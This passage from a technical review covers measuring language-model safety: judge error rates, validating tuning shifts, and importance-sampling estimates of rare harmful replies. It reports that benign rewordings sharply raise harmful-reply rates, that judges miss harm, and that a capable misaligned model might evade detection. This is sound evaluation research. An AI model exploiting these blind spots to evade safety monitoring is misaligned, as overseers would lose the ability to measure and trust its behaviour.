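The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on every model, which was not true here. The moderation tool flagged 34 harmless replies from Llama-3, most of them refusals that mentioned subjects such as bombs, and only 11 from Llama-2. It therefore rated Llama-3 less safe, at 7.7% against 3.5% for Llama-2. Another classifier rated Llama-2 less safe, at 4.4% against 1.9% for Llama-3, although the human labels showed little difference between the models. Safety tuning changes how a model phrases its replies, so a judge could easily have different error rates before and after it.

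The definition of a harmful reply or a refusal matters as much as the judge's accuracy. In one set of replies to biology prompts, *RefusalBench* (2026) counted refusals in 30.2% of trials under a strict definition and in 47.3% when it included partial compliance. Wan and colleagues found a harmful rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 and above on a scale from 1 to 5, and 1.3% when they counted only 5s.

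### A validation procedure

A researcher can check the tuning shift against behaviour in five steps.

1. Choose prompts that the developer did not use in training, and fix the reference replies and the definition of an unsafe reply in advance.
2. Sample about 20 replies to each prompt from both models, at a temperature of 1 and without truncation. Take a second set with the settings that users will have. For reasoning models, keep the traces.
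3. Have people label a few hundred replies from each model without knowing which model wrote them. Choose the judge that agrees with them best, and estimate its error rates for each model separately.
4. Compare the log-ratio with the unsafe-reply rate, prompt by prompt and checkpoint by checkpoint.
5. Read the replies wherever the two disagree.

The second step needs extra care with commercial services, because a refusal may not come from the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) sent 7,664 prompts to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A separate classifier blocked 794 of them, and the model wrote 790 refusals. Only refusals the model wrote belong in a comparison with its likelihoods.

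It is best to calculate the correlation across prompts within each model first, because pooling mixes in the overall difference between the models. The researcher can then test whether prompts with a larger tuning shift also had a larger fall in the unsafe-reply rate. Even a perfect measure would not reach a correlation of 1, because 20 samples give only a rough rate for each prompt. The researcher can estimate how rough the rates are by splitting each prompt's samples into halves. If the rates from the two halves have a correlation of 0.6, the highest correlation to expect with the full set is about 0.87. The actual figure will probably be lower, since Park and colleagues found that even the margin over a reply's own first five tokens only partly predicted the judge's verdict.

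Checkpoints also test whether the log-ratio follows changes in safety over the course of training. A test with only a pretrained model and a finished one is too easy. In Belo and colleagues' results, for instance, the rank correlation disappeared once the instruct models were left out. The OLMo 3 models that Latif and colleagues tested would provide a harder test. In the version trained for ordinary chat, the share of unsafe answers on one benchmark fell from 39.0% to 3.0% after supervised tuning, rose after DPO, and ended at 3.9% after reinforcement learning. DPO is designed to raise the log-ratio on its training pairs. If the log-ratio on new pairs also kept rising at that stage, it would have missed a real decline in safety. With only twelve checkpoints, though, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.87, and checkpoints from the same training run are not independent.

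The disagreements themselves often point to the cause.

| Disagreement | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The log-ratio favours safety, but the model replies harmfully | Many harmful wordings, or displacement | Score the sampled harmful replies under both models |
| The log-ratio favours harm, but the model replies safely | The model declines in other words or gives partial help | Score the sampled safe replies under both models |
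| Large shift, little change in the unsafe-reply rate | A change in wording, or counts near zero | Try paraphrased refusals and harder prompts |
| Small shift, large change in the unsafe-reply rate | Truncation, reasoning or judge error | Compare settings, average over traces and relabel by hand |

Scoring the sampled replies can show that the reference refusal is a poor example of how the model refuses. This is the case if, for example, the model's own refusals typically have a log-likelihood of −6 nats and the reference refusal has −45. The researcher can replace the reference with more typical refusals, drawn equally from both models, but then needs new prompts for the next test. The replacements will fit the old prompts partly because the models wrote them in response to those prompts.

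## Estimating how often unsafe replies occur

When every sampled reply is safe, a researcher has no harmful replies to compare with the log-ratio. A different likelihood ratio, the ratio of two models' probabilities for the same reply, can help by making very low rates of unsafe replies measurable.

The direct way to find the rate is plain sampling: draw replies from the model and report the share that the judge labels unsafe. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, then 500 samples contain no unsafe reply 95% of the time. The rest of the time the estimate is at least 1 in 500, which is 20 times too high. Bai, Dieker and Lam (2023) explain that researchers judge rare-event estimates by their relative error, the standard deviation divided by the true probability, because an error is tolerable only if it is small next to the quantity itself. For a rate r and k samples,

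relative error = √((1 − r) / (r × k))

At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a relative error of 10% takes about a million samples for each prompt.

Such low rates matter because these models receive so many messages. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). A behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per message could occur about 2,500 times a day.

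### What 10,000 samples reveal

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five safety-tuned models 313 harmful requests from the public benchmark StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks. The researchers first generated one greedy reply to each request, choosing the most likely token at every step, and then sampled 10,000 replies to each request at a temperature of 1. The benchmark's own classifier scored every reply from 0 to 1, and replies scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

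| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of the models look almost perfectly safe on greedy replies, but Llama-3.1-8B eventually gave a harmful reply to about three requests in four. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request.

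The right-hand column is very sensitive to the judge's mistakes, because a single false alarm among the 10,000 replies to a request counts that request as having a harmful reply. A judge that wrongly flags 1 safe reply in 10,000 would miscount 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful reply. Only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B had any flagged reply, so the judge's false-alarm rate on a typical request was probably no higher than about 1 in 50,000 for that model. The rate could be higher for the others, since false-alarm rates vary between models.

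### Sampling from a less safe model

Drawing 10,000 replies to every request takes too much computation for routine use. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, which draws replies from one model and reweights them to estimate a quantity for another. They estimate the unsafe-reply rate of a target model from the replies of a proposal model, an altered copy of the target that refuses less often.

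Write p for the target, q for the proposal, and h(y) for the judge's verdict on reply y, which is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not. The unsafe-reply rate for a prompt x is the total probability of all harmful replies:

r = Σ_y p(y | x) × h(y)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y | x) leaves the sum unchanged:

r = Σ_y q(y | x) × [p(y | x) / q(y | x)] × h(y)

The second sum is an average over replies drawn from the proposal. The ratio in brackets is the importance weight, w(y). With k replies from the proposal, the estimate is

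estimate = (1/k) × Σ w(yᵢ) × h(yᵢ)

Suppose the target gives harmful replies once in 10,000 samples and the proposal gives them half the time. If the proposal makes every harmful reply more likely by the same factor, that factor is 5,000 and each harmful reply has a weight of 0.0002. A sample of 500 replies contains about 250 harmful ones, and 250 × 0.0002 / 500 is 0.0001, the correct rate. The relative error is 4.5%, and plain sampling would need about 5 million replies to match it.

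The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can generate every harmful reply that the target can. The researcher must also compute both likelihoods with the target's sampling settings, since truncation or a different temperature changes p.

The importance weight is easy to confuse with the ratios in earlier sections.

| Quantity | Models compared | Texts scored |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-unsafe log-ratio | One | A safe and an unsafe reference reply |
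| Tuning shift | Two | A safe and an unsafe reference reply |
| Importance weight | Two | One reply, sampled from the proposal |

If the target were a tuned model and the proposal its base model, the log of an unsafe reply's importance weight would be the change in that reply's log-likelihood, which is one of the two terms of the tuning shift. Importance sampling averages over the harmful replies sampled from the proposal, so no single wording has to represent the others, whereas the tuning shift depends on which reference replies someone chose.

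### Why the weights become unequal

The best possible proposal would be the target with its safe replies removed. Every weight would then equal r, and a single sample would give the exact answer. Nobody can sample from this ideal model efficiently, but its KL divergence from the actual proposal can be used to estimate how many samples are needed. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that under fairly general conditions the number is about the exponential of that divergence. Plain sampling uses the target itself as the proposal, so the divergence is −log r, by the formula from *THINKSAFE* with harmful replies in place of safe ones. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the divergence is 9.2 nats, so plain sampling needs about 10,000 samples.

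A proposal that differs from the target at many positions can be much worse than plain sampling. The log of a reply's weight is a sum of one term per token, so small differences accumulate over the reply. Researchers measure the damage with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Ten equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one weight is 1 and the other nine are 0.01, it is 1.2.

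Suppose that each token in a harmful reply adds an independent, normally distributed term to the log-weight, with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. Over 200 tokens, the variance of the log-weight is 200 × 0.3², or 18. When log-weights are normal with variance s², the effective sample size is the actual sample size multiplied by exp(−s²), which here is exp(−18), or about 1.5 in 100 million. If the models differ on only the first five tokens, the variance is 0.45 and the multiplier is exp(−0.45), or about 64%.

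The table gives the relative error for 500 samples if half of the proposal's replies are harmful.

| Tokens on which the models differ | Effective fraction of the harmful replies | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 | 64% | 6.5% |
| First 20 | 17% | 15% |
| First 50 | 1.1% | 60% |
| All 200 | 0.0000015% | 51,000% |

In the last row, half of the expected total comes from the largest 1 in 90,000 weights. A sample of 500 will almost certainly contain none of these, so the estimate will usually be much too low. The effective sample size computed from those 500 replies is of little use for detecting this problem, because by definition it cannot fall below 1.

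The variance exaggerates the problem somewhat because it depends heavily on extreme weights. In this example the KL divergence is 9 nats, so the rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis gives a threshold of about 8,100 harmful replies, while the effective fraction implies 66 million harmful replies for each effective one. Both numbers are too high for a method meant to save samples. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), which applies the same rule to rare events, shows that the gap between the two measures has no upper limit, and that the mean squared error can be infinite even when the KL divergence is finite.

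Angell and colleagues limit the weights in two ways. The first is to draw each token from a blend that gives the target's distribution a share α and the altered copy's the rest. The blend gives every token at least α times its probability under the target, so no single token can multiply the weight by more than 1/α. If α is 0.2, the limit is 5 for one token and 3,125 for five. Over 200 tokens, the limit is about 10¹⁴⁰, which is too high to offer practical protection.

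The second way is to switch back to the target after the first few tokens. After that, the two likelihoods are equal for each token, so each ratio is 1 and the weight stops changing. This case corresponds to the top rows of the table.

Switching back works only if the target continues a harmful reply that the altered copy has begun. Qi and colleagues found that models with shallow safety tuning often do this when given the first tokens of a harmful answer. A model that has learned to recover from such openings would mostly refuse after an early switch. The researcher would then have to switch later and accept more unequal weights, so better safety tuning may make the remaining risk harder to measure.

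### How accurate the estimates are

Angell and colleagues used a tenth of the requests to choose one proposal for each target model, then compared importance sampling with estimates from 10,000 plain samples per request. Importance sampling matched those estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could measure rates of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. They also estimated how often two of the models flattered the user or made up facts in response to harmless but leading questions. Importance sampling had a larger advantage for flattery, which was the rarer of the two.

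The accuracy check left out every request for which none of the 10,000 plain samples was harmful. For Olmo-3-7B, that would leave about 56 of the 313 requests. The check therefore covers the requests with the highest rates of harmful replies, where importance sampling is least necessary. Even for these requests, the reference values are rough. Ten harmful replies in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 is included only if at least one sample is harmful, and its reference value is then at least ten times too high.

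Liu and colleagues tested the method independently and got less favourable results. They used requests from the same benchmark and Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples, and averaged over five runs.

| Type of request | Rate from 10,000 plain samples | Importance-sampling estimate | Error | Share of proposal's replies that were harmful | Effective number of harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 31% | 2.3% | 5.9 |
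| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 44% | 1.9% | 4.7 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 129% | 0.4% | 1.0 |

For the first two types, the proposal gave harmful replies less often than the target did. Plain sampling would have found about 27 harmful replies to the disinformation requests in 1,024 samples, all with equal weight. By the relative-error formula, the combined estimate from five such runs would typically have been off by 9%, 7% and 28% for the three types. The test is good evidence that a badly fitting proposal is worse than plain sampling, but weaker evidence about how the method performs with a proposal that fits well, or at the much lower rates it was designed for.

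Liu and colleagues also tested a lower rate, with a small model that writes children's stories. About 13 in a million continuations of one opening were toxic. The proposal raised this to 45%, and the average estimate over 40 runs was 35% too high. But the standard deviation between runs was more than twice the average estimate, so a single run could easily be wrong by a large factor.

Their own method, weighted ensemble, samples only from the target. While the model writes many replies at once, the method pauses at intervals, groups the unfinished replies by how they are developing, and gives each group a similar number of continuations. Rare but promising openings therefore get more attempts, and the method adjusts each reply's weight to keep the estimate unbiased. In the three tests on Llama-3.1-8B, its errors were 14%, 16% and 26%, clearly lower than those of importance sampling but no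 lower overall than the plain-sampling errors calculated above. On the story opening, its best versions had errors of 1% to 4%, though individual runs still varied by more than the rate itself.

Weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the score that a story needed to count as toxic and reused their old samples. With the widest definition, importance sampling underestimated the rate by 58%, because the proposal had concentrated on stories that met the old definition. Most versions of weighted ensemble were off by about 2% or less. A developer using importance sampling would therefore need new samples, and perhaps a new proposal, after revising a safety policy.

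Another alternative is to extrapolate from less safe versions of the model. Pernice and Aranguri did this in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* to estimate how often Qwen 3 4B complies with harmful requests. They took requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row and tried to predict which would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies, and it did better than a simple form of importance sampling. The test measures how well a method ranks requests by risk, so a method could pass it and still give rates that are consistently too high or too low.

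### Rewording a request

An estimate for one prompt may not apply to another prompt with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the models' safety tuning, and then estimated the unsafe-reply rate for every version. The table compares two of the original requests with their most harmful rewordings.

| Request | Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
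|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.15% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.14% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 19% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 28% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 45% |

For the second request, Phi-4's rate rises by a factor of about 200,000. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences, because an estimate can be the highest partly by luck. The researchers therefore drew 100 plain samples for the original and the worst rewording of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewordings. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The effect is real, although a typical rewording would matter less than the worst of 25.

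This sensitivity also limits what researchers can conclude from a tuning shift on one prompt. If a synonym can change the unsafe-reply rate a thousandfold, they should score several wordings of each request.

### Forecasts for prompts nobody has tested

Developers want to know the risk from prompts that users have not sent yet. Angell and colleagues forecast the chance that at least one of n new prompts has an unsafe-reply rate above some threshold τ. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a rate of τ or less, and the new prompts are independent draws from the same population, then

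P(at least one rate above τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If one prompt in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, a thousand new prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. The researchers estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and predicted the worst rates among the other 70%. The predictions were close, but the test was easy. The random split put some version of nearly every request in both parts, so the researchers never had to predict rates for a new kind of request.

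A forecast based only on observed rates also fails above the highest one, where F is 1 and the predicted chance of exceeding that rate is 0 however many prompts users send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, deal with this by extrapolating. They convert each prompt's probability p of producing a harmful output into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory suggests that, for the riskiest prompts, this score should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in a test set and extend it.

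Suppose the probability p of an unsafe reply is typically 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest in 1,000. Multiplying the number of prompts by ten then reduces −log p by a third. If −log p falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, p is about 0.2% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues used a proxy instead of measuring the unsafe-reply rate. They computed the probability of one prewritten harmful text, such as a sentence of instructions for making a dangerous chemical, after each prompt. This takes one pass through the network, so they could test 100,000 prompts for each of 19 substances. The text is only one possible harmful reply, so its probability is a lower bound on the unsafe-reply rate. Forecasts can still show how risk grows with the number of prompts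 if the text makes up about the same share of all harmful replies for each prompt.

The extreme-value method used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Its forecasts were off by an average factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude) and were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal curve to all the prompts, was off by a factor of about 250. It gave underestimates in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

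Jones and colleagues repeated the test on a smaller scale with sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, counting a reply as harmful if it contained a keyword specific to the substance. The forecasts were again accurate, but each prompt required 100 to 500 samples. Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling to reduce that number, and Angell and colleagues present their method as meeting this need.

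The overall risk depends on the unsafe-reply rates of all the prompts, not only the highest. Ten thousand prompts that each have an unsafe-reply rate of 1 in 10,000 have a 63% chance of producing at least one unsafe reply. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the combined risk could be high even when no single prompt was especially dangerous.

### Rare outputs over random inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use importance sampling for a related problem in which only the prompts are random. They estimate how often the model's most likely next token is a particular rare one when prompts are drawn from a known distribution. They weight each prompt by the ratio of its probability under that distribution to its probability under one that favours prompts likely to produce the rare token.

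Their models had only one to four layers, so they could check the estimates against brute-force sampling. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts to find tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The estimation methods could use only about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling did better than a method that fitted a curve to the network's internal activations and extrapolated it, and both did better than plain sampling.

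Importance sampling fails here if the search finds no prompt that produces the token. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to make it infeasible to find an input with a given output. It is easy to estimate the probability of any one output by treating the outputs as random, but no practical search will find an input that produces it. Parulekar and Liu (2026) later tested similar small models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. They argue that the choice of method should depend on whether it is worse to underestimate the probability, which can hide a real failure, or to overestimate it, which can waste an auditor's time.

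### Where the estimates fail

The estimate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 is the clearest example of one that nobody can check, because plain sampling would take about 200 billion replies to find a single harmful one. The estimate does show that the harmful replies sampled from the proposal were extremely unlikely under Phi-4, but harmful replies outside that sample could be far more likely.

A made-up example shows how this happens. The target has two harmful replies, each with a probability of 0.00005, so the true rate is 1 in 10,000. The proposal gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.0001, so their weights are 0.0001 and 0.5, respectively. In 95% of runs with 500 samples, the second reply never appears and the estimate is about 0.00005, half the true rate. In most of the other runs, it appears once and adds 0.001, which makes the estimate about ten times too high. The estimates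 average to the true rate over all runs, although any single estimate is likely to be wrong.

The usual diagnostic, effective sample size, does not reveal the problem. It looks perfect in the 95% of runs without the second reply, because all the harmful replies in those runs have the same weight. Mixing in some of the target's distribution ensures that the proposal can produce every harmful reply, but some may still not appear within 500 samples. In the study by Angell and colleagues, one harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B began with a warning that the activity was illegal and then gave the instructions anyway. A proposal that complies immediately might rarely produce such a reply.

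High estimates are therefore more trustworthy than low ones. Importance-sampling estimates are never negative and are correct on average, so an estimate can exceed ten times the true rate in at most 10% of runs. Underestimates have no such limit. If the judge is reliable, a high estimate is good evidence of risk, but a very low one may only mean that the proposal missed the most likely failures.

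Researchers can check an estimate of one in a billion when a computer can recognise the event exactly. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested more than 300 events, including the appearance of particular tokens in the output, in models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. Each event had an independent estimate of its probability, some as low as 10⁻⁹. They used their own form of importance sampling on GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate. For an event rarer than 1 in 10 million, 95% of the estimates were, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the true value, which is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion. It is still unknown whether the method works as well for harmful advice, which takes many forms and needs a judge to recognise it.

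Yang and colleagues also compared their method with one from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026). That method repeatedly rewrites the end of a text and favours versions closer to the rare event. It found no examples of events with verified probabilities below about 1 in 100,000. One likely reason is that small changes to a text seldom produce a very different kind of text.

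The judge sets another limit, because the rate that importance sampling estimates includes its false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal in a million, it would report a rate of one in a million for a perfectly safe model. An estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² can fall below that level only because the proposal produces so few refusals that the judge's rare mistakes on them never enter the sample. The judge can also miss real harm, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model might produce harmful replies that the judge cannot detect.

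Longer outputs make the weights harder to control. For a model that reasons before it answers, the weight has to cover the reasoning, which can add thousands of tokens, as well as the answer. Angell and colleagues give the formula for this case but tested only models that answer directly, in a single exchange.

Finally, their method requires the target's weights, both to build the proposal and to score its replies, so outside researchers cannot use it on most commercial models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method for models whose internals are hidden. It defines a series of increasingly severe events and multiplies together the probabilities of reaching each event from the one before. For example, four steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each give a rate of 1 in 10,000, and researchers need far fewer samples to measure each step than to measure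 the final rate directly.
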